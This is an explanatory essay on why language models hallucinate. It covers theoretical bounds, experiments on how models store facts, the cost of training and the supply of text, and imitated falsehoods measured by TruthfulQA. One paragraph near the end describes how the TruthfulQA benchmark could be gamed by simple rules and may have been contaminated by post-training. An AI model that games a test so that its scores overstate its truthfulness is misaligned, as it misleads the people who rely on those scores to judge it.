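Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training models on data whose singleton rate they controlled. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026 and lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers. Miao and Kearns used the 2023 bound as a guide and did not check the inequality itself, because the strength of each effect varied a good deal between models and datasets.

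Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data came from the film database IMDb, with each entry listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied how often entries repeated, trained each model on 10,000 entries, and had it generate 10,000 more. A generated entry that gave Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*, for example, would count as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

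The bigram models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, it does not predict an increase all the way to 100%.

The researchers then fine-tuned four small neural networks, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job title and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, hallucinated less when they wrote freely, and answered more accurately when asked for a particular fact.

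These results support the claim that repetition reduces hallucination, but they don't directly show the effect of a larger corpus. Miao and Kearns kept the number of training examples fixed, so a dataset with fewer singletons also covered fewer people. Developers usually add text to a corpus to broaden what it covers.

Another experiment in the study kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately disturbed the models' calibration by repeating some of the training examples. If the theory is right, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less. With the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving every example the same extra weight removed the effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

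Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%. In GPT-2, the same repetition increased hallucination when done late in training but reduced it by 8–10% when done early. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference to any of the four models.

The 40% reduction was in text the model wrote freely. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed at about the level it had reached before the intervention, while a model trained without the intervention kept improving, so the reduction did not come from greater knowledge. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and so generated uncertain details less often. They also warn that training this way could bias a model towards the repeated facts.

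### What the bound does not cover

The theorems concern base models, which very few people use directly. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for these models. Theorem 1 implies that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated, but post-training can produce a miscalibrated model. A developer can reward the model for saying "I don't know" where its training text would have given a date, and the bound then no longer applies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes far fewer errors than its predecessor with about the same accuracy, may be an example. Whether post-training usually has this effect depends on how developers score their models, which is the subject of the other half of the *Nature* paper.

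The singleton bound also leaves out facts that follow a rule. A model can learn from examples how to compare numbers, then correctly compare a pair that nobody has compared in writing. Many facts about people are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala note that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and would make fewer false claims about what they ate. They also acknowledge that real text, in which one document contains many related facts, might allow lower hallucination rates than their idealised version.

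Even for arbitrary facts, the theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate, and models can hallucinate far more often than that, as they do with references to books and articles. Publication details appear on authors' web pages, in CVs, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training text, and the minimum for them should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

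Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors may come from the model's own limits rather than from gaps in the text. Their example is the trigram model, standard in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". Whether it continues with "her mind" or "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

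A modern neural network does not have this limitation, but it still stores titles less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a model with far more parameters than there are articles must also use those parameters for many other kinds of information. They consider this a good reason to let a model look up facts in a database as it writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

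## How much data and model size does it take to store a fact reliably?

A language model can get a fact wrong even when the correct answer is in its training text. To measure how often this happens, researchers trained models on entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in three parts, such as "Peru, capital, Lima". The training text contained no wrong answers, and each pass over it showed every fact once. The researchers then gave each model the first two parts of an entry and counted a wrong completion as a hallucination.

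The models had between about 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a fixed set of facts, larger models and those trained for longer hallucinated less. But reducing the rate to 5% took a model about ten times larger, and so about ten times more computation, than a standard rule from 2022 recommends for that amount of text. The rule is designed to get the best next-word prediction from a given amount of computation, and that doesn't require a model to remember every fact. The model also needed at least 20 passes over the text, while developers have usually preferred about one. Longer training could also make the models worse at completing entries they had never seen.

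When the researchers added more facts but kept the model size and the number of passes the same, the hallucination rate rose. The extra text repeated nothing the model had already read, so the same parameters had to store more facts. In ordinary web text, by contrast, new pages restate many old facts. The researchers suggest that this repetition is why larger corpora usually help, and it may partly explain why Llama 3 missed fewer trivia questions than Llama 2.

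### How many facts fit in a parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a model can hold. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, then trained models on short biographies of them. Since the details were random, a model could not work them out and had to store them.

They measured this knowledge in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a birth date picked from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits. A model has stored all 16 if it gives the right date with certainty, and none if it assigns every date the same probability.

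A model could store about two bits per parameter when it was trained on each fact 1,000 times, but only about one bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. These counts include every wording of the fact, so a single pass over a large corpus can provide thousands of exposures to a well-known fact and only one to an obscure fact.

For example, a dataset might describe 10 million of these invented people. Besides a name, each has six facts (the five above plus gender), which together take 47.6 bits, so the model has to store 60 million facts, or 476 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models learned a dataset almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 264 million parameters would be enough, which is a very small model by current standards.

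A typical biography in the experiment is about 54 words long, so 1,000 exposures for each of 10 million people would take about 540 billion words of text.

By the same law, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Yet much larger models still get Wikipedia facts wrong. One reason is that most obscure facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text. Another is that models use some of their parameters on text with few useful facts.

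Other estimates of capacity vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter and a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. A trillion parameters is within reach of the largest models, but training them 100 times on everything a general assistant should know would be much harder.

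Changing the model's design seems to make little difference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that several common architectures stored about the same amount after 1,000 exposures, though after 100, some stored up to 1.3 times as much as others. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared two 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on the same text. One used attention, the standard way for a model to combine information from different parts of a text, and the other used an alternative called a state-space model. Each answered only 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly, and both gave wrong answers to 182 of them. The scores are so low that the test could have missed a small difference.

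### Why repetition matters

Experiments on how models learn help explain why a fact needs so many exposures. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies and tracked their knowledge during training. The models soon learned general patterns, such as what a birth date looks like and which answers are common. Their progress then stalled. They could produce a plausible birth date for anyone but could not match dates to people. They began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau.

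The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the models formed the internal connections that link a name to the facts stored about it. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the plateau, because the model could develop those connections from the frequently mentioned people. But it then learned about the others more slowly. Changing the balance during training worked better than keeping it fixed.

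Zucchet and colleagues also found that the models began to hallucinate as soon as they could recall facts about people in the training data. They became overconfident about people who were not in it, so learning more facts did not teach them the limits of what they had learned.

Varying the wording of the repetitions also helps. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored slightly more when trained on many differently worded versions of a biography than when trained on a single version 1,000 times. In their earlier research, varied wording made a much larger difference to whether models could use what they stored. A model trained on only one wording could memorise the biography word for word and still answer almost no questions about it.

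### Rare facts in real training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, looked for the same effect in real corpora. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. This is a rough measure, because only a third of the 300 such documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

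BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who could read the source text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, since the model had mostly gotten those wrong the first time.

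Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, and extending that trend gave more than 10^18 parameters. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15, which is still hundreds of times more than Grok 4's reported 3 trillion. The forecast assumed that developers would keep training models the same way, usually with a single pass over the text. The researchers suggested that more passes over a smaller dataset might work better for factual questions.

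### Teaching a model by rewriting its sources

The most encouraging results from adding data come from training on the same facts rewritten in many ways. In Active Reading, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline, writing quiz questions or connecting its facts to related ones. The model then writes new text following each suggestion, and the researchers train it on that text.

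In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and trained the model on the articles containing those answers. Each method used about 4 billion words of training text. The last two rows show models that could read the relevant article while answering.

| Model and training | Correct answers |
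|---|---|
| 8B model, no extra training | 7% |
| 8B model, original articles repeated | 16% |
| 8B model, paraphrases | 26% |
| 8B model, generated questions and answers | 48% |
| 8B model, Active Reading | 66% |
| 8B model, no extra training, with the article | 66% |
| 70B model, with the article | 91% |

Active Reading removed almost two-thirds of the original model's failures. The trained model could then answer questions from memory about as well as the original model could with the articles provided. The researchers had told the model what kind of test to prepare for, but it still scored 63% without that information.

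Variety seems to explain much of the improvement. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the facts in the test than Active Reading, but their wording was more repetitive. The benefit from paraphrases levelled off early, while Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words.

This success depended on choosing the right articles, which make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and by mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They don't know why the ordinary text helped. The weaker versions still gave plausible answers. Asked who won an engineering award in 2010, one answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

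The researchers then applied the method to all 6 million articles and generated a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. They trained the model on this text and an equal amount of ordinary text, going over both four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7% to 24%. That beat the 17% of Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times larger, and nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

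Even so, the model still failed on about 76% of the questions. Its failures fell by only about a sixth, compared with almost two-thirds after training on the selected articles. On TriviaQA, where the facts are better known, accuracy rose by four percentage points, from 64% to 69% (both rounded).

Rewriting therefore works best for facts that a developer can identify in advance and that a reliable source already states. It can't supply facts the source leaves out, and Allen-Zhu and Li warn that rewritten text sometimes contains hallucinations. It also helps less with questions that require reasoning. On a test about company accounts, Active Reading raised accuracy from 6% to 27%, while a larger model that could read the documents while answering reached 57%.

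### Why adding facts late can backfire

Another approach is to teach the model the facts it still doesn't know after pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of questions and answers, with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

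The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adjusted to the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped early, before the model had learned many of them, but they reduced its accuracy once it had. After training only on unknown facts, the model answered 37.5% of a separate set of questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 25.8% once it had learned everything in the training set. On the facts it had originally known best, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

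The damage also spread to other kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support. In a further test, half of the training facts were unknown to the model, and the researchers replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, which is about 36% correct and 22% wrong overall. When it had to answer every question, it got 43% right and 57% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell as training went on.

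Zucchet and colleagues suggest that new facts may overwrite old ones. In their experiments, training on facts about new people quickly corrupted the stored associations for people in the earlier training data. If this explanation is right, mixing in earlier training text should help, as it did for Lin and colleagues. But their poorly performing models still gave sensible answers of the right kind, so they doubt that forgetting is the whole explanation.

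*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most earlier experiments used short questions and mixed several types of knowledge, which makes the effect hard to characterize precisely. It also describes research in which newly taught answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but Meta applied the same principle to Llama 3 by matching its instruction-tuning examples to what the model already knew. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn new knowledge late if the extra training looks more like pretraining, with varied text and plenty of older material.

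### More text, more repetition or more parameters

Extra training data can add new facts, repeat old ones or do both. Kandpal and colleagues found that different web corpora largely emphasise the same facts. When they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another general corpus would therefore mostly repeat facts that were already common. They expected only small gains on rare facts from making a dataset five times larger.

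Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, compared the effects of model size and topic coverage. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked details such as the title, authors and year, and gave each reference a score between 0 and 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this formula:

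- quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the results. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single model family.

In the Llama family, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. Across all four families, models scored only about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many publications. At those rates, a topic would need more than 600 times as many publications to match the gain from ten times as many parameters. However, new publications mostly add new facts, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of repeating the same fact.

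Smith and colleagues suggest that models store many facts in overlapping patterns, which interfere with one another. Repeating a fact strengthens its pattern, while adding parameters reduces the interference. They note that their results fit this explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, a model could invent details about a paper even when its training text mentions that paper several times, because interference from other papers is stronger than what the model has stored about that one.

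With a fixed amount of text, covering more facts means repeating each one less. The 540 billion words that mention 10 million people 1,000 times each could instead mention 100 million people 100 times each. By Allen-Zhu and Li's law, the model would store only about one bit per parameter, so it would need about 5 billion parameters instead of 264 million, roughly 20 times as many for ten times as many people. The same number of words could mention 10 billion people once each. But a model trained on text that never repeats a name would have little evidence that a birth date belongs to a particular person, which is one of the reasons Zucchet and colleagues give for the plateau.

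## What would the extra data and training cost, and does enough text exist?

Covering more facts takes both more text and more parameters, and the cost of training rises with the product of the two. For a standard language model:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers measure compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

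The standard rule from 2022 is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who follows it and collects eight times as much text will also train a model eight times as large, so the run takes 64 times as much compute.

Developers often depart from the rule. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, which makes sense if many people will use the model, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the model stays the same size, eight times the text takes only eight times the compute. But a parameter can hold only a couple of bits of knowledge, so a model that never grows eventually has no room for new facts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the compute formula, so adding parameters to store more facts takes less compute in these models.

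### What frontier training runs cost

Published estimates differ partly because they count different things. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) counted the cost of electricity and the value the hardware lost during each training run. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses the institute's database to follow the most expensive run to date.

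In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of a company's spending on research compute went to final runs, which produce a released model. The most recent figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which Tom's Hardware analyses in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Item | Cost | What it includes | Source |
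|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, final run | $40 million | Hardware's loss of value, energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| GPT-4, hardware | $800 million | Buying the chips, servers and network | Cottier and colleagues |
| Costliest run up to July 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Hardware's loss of value, energy | Poleg |
| OpenAI, final runs, 2024 | About $500 million | Compute for released models | Denain and Wu |
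| OpenAI, research compute, 2024 | About $5 billion | Final runs, experiments, unreleased models, generated data | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | Compute for training, research and the company's own use of Claude | Tom's Hardware |

None of these figures includes staff costs. For four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in more detail, including GPT-4, researchers' pay and shares made up 29% to 49% of the development cost. The cost of a final training run also leaves out most of the research compute, because final runs used only about 10% of it at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. But a developer who only wanted to train on more text would not have to repeat every experiment, so the cost of the final run is the better guide to what extra data costs.

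Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that pace, the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in cost at 3.5 times a year. Training compute has grown faster, at five times a year, but a dollar spent on chips also buys more compute than before.

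OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but it did not do so for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. By the formula, a hundredfold increase is enough to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

No firm estimate exists for the closed models of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The largest training run on public record in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimated at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

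Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by multiplying the hours of chip time a run needs by the hourly rental price. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed, both within the ranges they use, Grok 4's run cost about $1.1 billion. That is well above the hundreds of millions in Poleg's chart, but much of the gap may come from the method. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave estimates about twice as high as their own method, since most large developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

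### The price of halving an error rate

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the error rate on rare facts is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of training text, one of the cases worked out earlier, so halving the rate takes eight times as much text. Suppose a developer starts with an error rate of 20% and 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3. The developer follows the 20-token rule and pays the rental price assumed for Grok 4.

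| | Starting point | One halving | Three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on rare facts | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 120 trillion | 7,680 trillion |
| Parameters | 750 billion | 6 trillion | 384 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Cost of the final run | $150 million | $10 billion | $40 trillion |

The first halving of the error rate would be expensive but conceivable for a large AI company. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Three halvings would cost more than the United States economy produces in a year, and the model would still get one rare fact in 40 wrong.

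These costs depend heavily on the assumed exponent. If errors fell with the square root of the data, halving them once would cost about $2.4 billion, and halving them three times would cost about $600 billion. At the slowest rate considered earlier, where each halving takes about 2,000 times as much text, the first halving alone would cost about $600 trillion. The Llama trivia results pointed towards that slowest rate, though they are a crude guide.

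Keeping the model at 750 billion parameters would lower these costs. In the cube-root case, one halving would cost $1.2 billion and three would cost $77 billion. But the figure for three halvings assumes that the same parameters could absorb 512 times as much text, which the storage experiments make very doubtful.

### How much text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, with figures later updated to 2024) estimates the supply of text written by people. It puts the indexed web, meaning the pages search engines can find, at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It puts the whole web, including closed platforms, at about 3,100 trillion.

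Much of this text is junk or near-duplicates. The researchers judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without seriously weakening a model, which is roughly 50 to 200 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens. One halving in the illustration needs 120 trillion tokens, so it could take most of the usable text on the indexed web. Three halvings need more than twice as much text as the whole web contains, including the junk.

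Villalobos and colleagues also projected that a single training run would use the entire stock of web text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the researchers expected the stock to grow by at most 10% a year. Developers would reach that point about a year earlier if they trained models on many more tokens per parameter than the standard rule recommends.

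They put the stock at the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, after removing poor text and allowing for repeated passes over the rest. Training on all of it under the standard rule would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. At the rental price used above, that would cost about $110 billion.

Stanford HAI reports that leading AI researchers have publicly claimed that the supply of high-quality human text is exhausted, a state they call "peak data". Outsiders can't check this because the training sets are undisclosed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data, rather than compute, will be the constraint in the long run, because web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially. It says shortages are already acute in medical text and in languages other than English. Many facts that are rare in English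 web text are probably recorded there.

#### Repeating the same text

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeated passes help, but each helps less than the last. Citing that research, Villalobos and colleagues report that repetition can make up for having as much as 75% less text, and that the benefit levels off at the equivalent of a dataset 3 to 15 times as large. In their own forecast, they capped the gain at fivefold because larger gains would need an impractical number of passes.

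Adding program code let Muennighoff and colleagues stretch the data by another factor of two. However, they measured models' general performance, and code contains few facts about people or events.

Repeating the training text could still help a model retain facts that the text mentions only once or twice, as in the knowledge-graph experiment, which needed at least 20 passes. But each pass takes as much compute as training on the same amount of new text, so 20 passes in the one-halving example would raise the cost from about $10 billion to about $200 billion.

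#### Private and model-written text

Private text is plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Adding this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Training on people's messages would also seriously violate their privacy, and no single company has access to all the messages. Messages contain many facts that appear nowhere else, but most are about private lives, and a general assistant should not repeat them.

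Models can also write training text themselves. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. In a year, that comes to about as many words as all the high-quality text in Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages. Training on generated text has worked best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the results. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that generated text can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. Mixing generated and human text can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone.

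For factual knowledge, generated text is mainly useful for repeating existing facts, as in Active Reading. A model writing without a source can only restate what it learned in training, including any errors.

### Paying for the words

Developers have collected most of their training text from the web for almost nothing. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training data of 64 models. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that the writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

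Even so, the data generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training run. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would cost about $26 billion to write. The additional text for one halving would cost about $180 billion, or 18 times as much as the compute. Villalobos and colleagues reach a similar figure by a different method. They estimate that ten million people typing full time for a year would produce about 70 trillion words, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

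Text that teaches rare facts would cost far more per word, because someone has to research the facts. Kandpal and Raffel's method gives a value of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition.

Licensing existing text is cheaper than commissioning it. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements between AI developers and publishers such as The Atlantic, Wiley and Vox Media, and platforms such as Reddit, but note that most authors whose work appears in training data receive nothing. Many of these deals probably cover text that developers could already reach on the web, so they would add cost but little new text. Archives behind paywalls, however, can contain facts that the open web does not.

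Authors and publishers have also sued developers. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If the books were as long as typical novels, they would amount to about 0.3% of the text that Meta used for Llama 3. Kandpal and Raffel's method values a novel at $150. The settlement gives some idea of how far the cost of data could rise if courts or legislators required developers to pay for it, although a settlement over piracy is not a market price.

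Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of writing the training data with the annual revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of them, including three for which it was more than the full year's revenue.

### Falling prices and shared costs

Defenders of scale can reply that training will get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Training methods are improving too. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 6.

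If both trends continued, the $10 billion run would cost $150 million after about three years, and the $40 trillion run would cost the same after nine or ten. With better chips alone, reaching that price would take about 10 years for the first run and about 31 for the second.

The shorter times are probably too optimistic for rare facts. A model can perform better on most tests by reasoning better or by training on cleaner text, without storing more facts. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection of its training data. But by Allen-Zhu and Li's law, it could hold only about a ninetieth as many facts as Grok 4. Greater efficiency also doesn't help with facts that are missing from the available text.

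The other reply is that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all the model's users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which left a great deal for research and training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, about the price of one halving in the illustration. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. However, a larger model also needs more compute for every answer, and that cost grows with the number of users.

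Cost therefore doesn't make any written fact impossible to learn in principle, and the richest developers could pay for a first large reduction in errors if the exponent is favourable. They cannot afford the later reductions using general web text at anything like current prices, and they would probably run out of suitable text before they ran out of money.

Cost is a much stronger reason to look for cheaper remedies, including better-chosen data. The extra training in the Active Reading experiment on all of Wikipedia cost less than $1 million by the compute formula and rental price used above, excluding the cost of generating the text. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 405B on SimpleQA, and training Llama would have cost about $80 million if Meta used 15 trillion tokens. The test favoured the small model because Wikipedia contains most of the answers, but a developer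 who knows which facts users need can give any model the same advantage.

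## Can a training corpus be cleared of falsehoods, and does it need to be?

No developer can guarantee that a corpus of trillions of words is free of falsehoods. But a model can still answer most questions correctly, because true statements usually outnumber false ones and because models learn to some extent which kinds of text are reliable. False text does the most harm on rare facts, where there is little true text to outweigh it, and a base model would make errors about these facts even if all its training text were true.

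### How falsehoods get into the training text

Many falsehoods come from people who believe them. Some websites claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and pretraining adjusts a model to predict that sentence like any other. Fiction and satire add statements that their writers never meant as fact. Isaac Asimov's stories and the many discussions of them describe robots that obey the Three Laws of Robotics, and a model trained on these texts may generate the claim that real machines obey the laws too.

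Other statements were true when written but no longer are. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) point out that a corpus can contain several versions of a changing fact without clear dates. A model may then mix up the versions, or recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

Some people also publish falsehoods deliberately. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that a pro-Russian network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers. Such articles can reach a chatbot through web search as well as through training. Language models also write a growing share of the web, and their hallucinations can end up in the training text of later models.

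### Larger models used to repeat more misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of imitated falsehoods. The researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. An answer counted as truthful if it made no false statement, so "no comment" qualified. The researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

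The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, was truthful on 58% of the questions when its instructions encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the instructions had a large effect on how often the model was truthful but little effect on how often it was both truthful and informative, so the encouragement seems mainly to have produced more non-committal answers.

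Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest only repeated that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless.

Lin, Hilton and Evans had expected this pattern. A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, so it should make fewer errors caused by poor learning, such as mistakes in multiplication. But where people often write something false, a model that predicts the text more accurately repeats the falsehood more often.

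The researchers had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model. But a separate family of models, whose answers were not used to filter the questions, showed the same trend. The researchers also changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, so the wording of the questions was probably not the cause.

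#### What happened with later models

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the test's creators, reported that the most capable models now often had the highest scores. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, and even base models seemed to improve with size.

Post-training explains much of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but was much better after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The 2025 update likewise found that base models scored well below post-trained models of similar general ability. This suggests that the base models had often learned both the true answer and the misconception, and that post-training made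 them more likely to give the true answer.

Post-training doesn't always have this effect. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that the accuracy of several open models on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after post-training. The effect presumably depends on whether the people rating the answers notice and reward the truth.

Factors other than truthfulness can also raise TruthfulQA scores. OpenAI didn't check whether GPT-4's post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, and developers may have used the test to guide their work. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the wrong options often resembled one another. The test's creators responded with a version that has only two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher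 on it, so they probably hadn't been relying on the resemblance between wrong options.

Newer results also show no sign that larger models are less truthful overall. *aiXamine* (2026) averages seven hallucination tests, including TruthfulQA. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters scored 33 out of 100, and the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion scored 51, 57 and 58. GPT-5 scored 84. The average also covers trivia and faithfulness to documents, so it is only indirect evidence about misconceptions.

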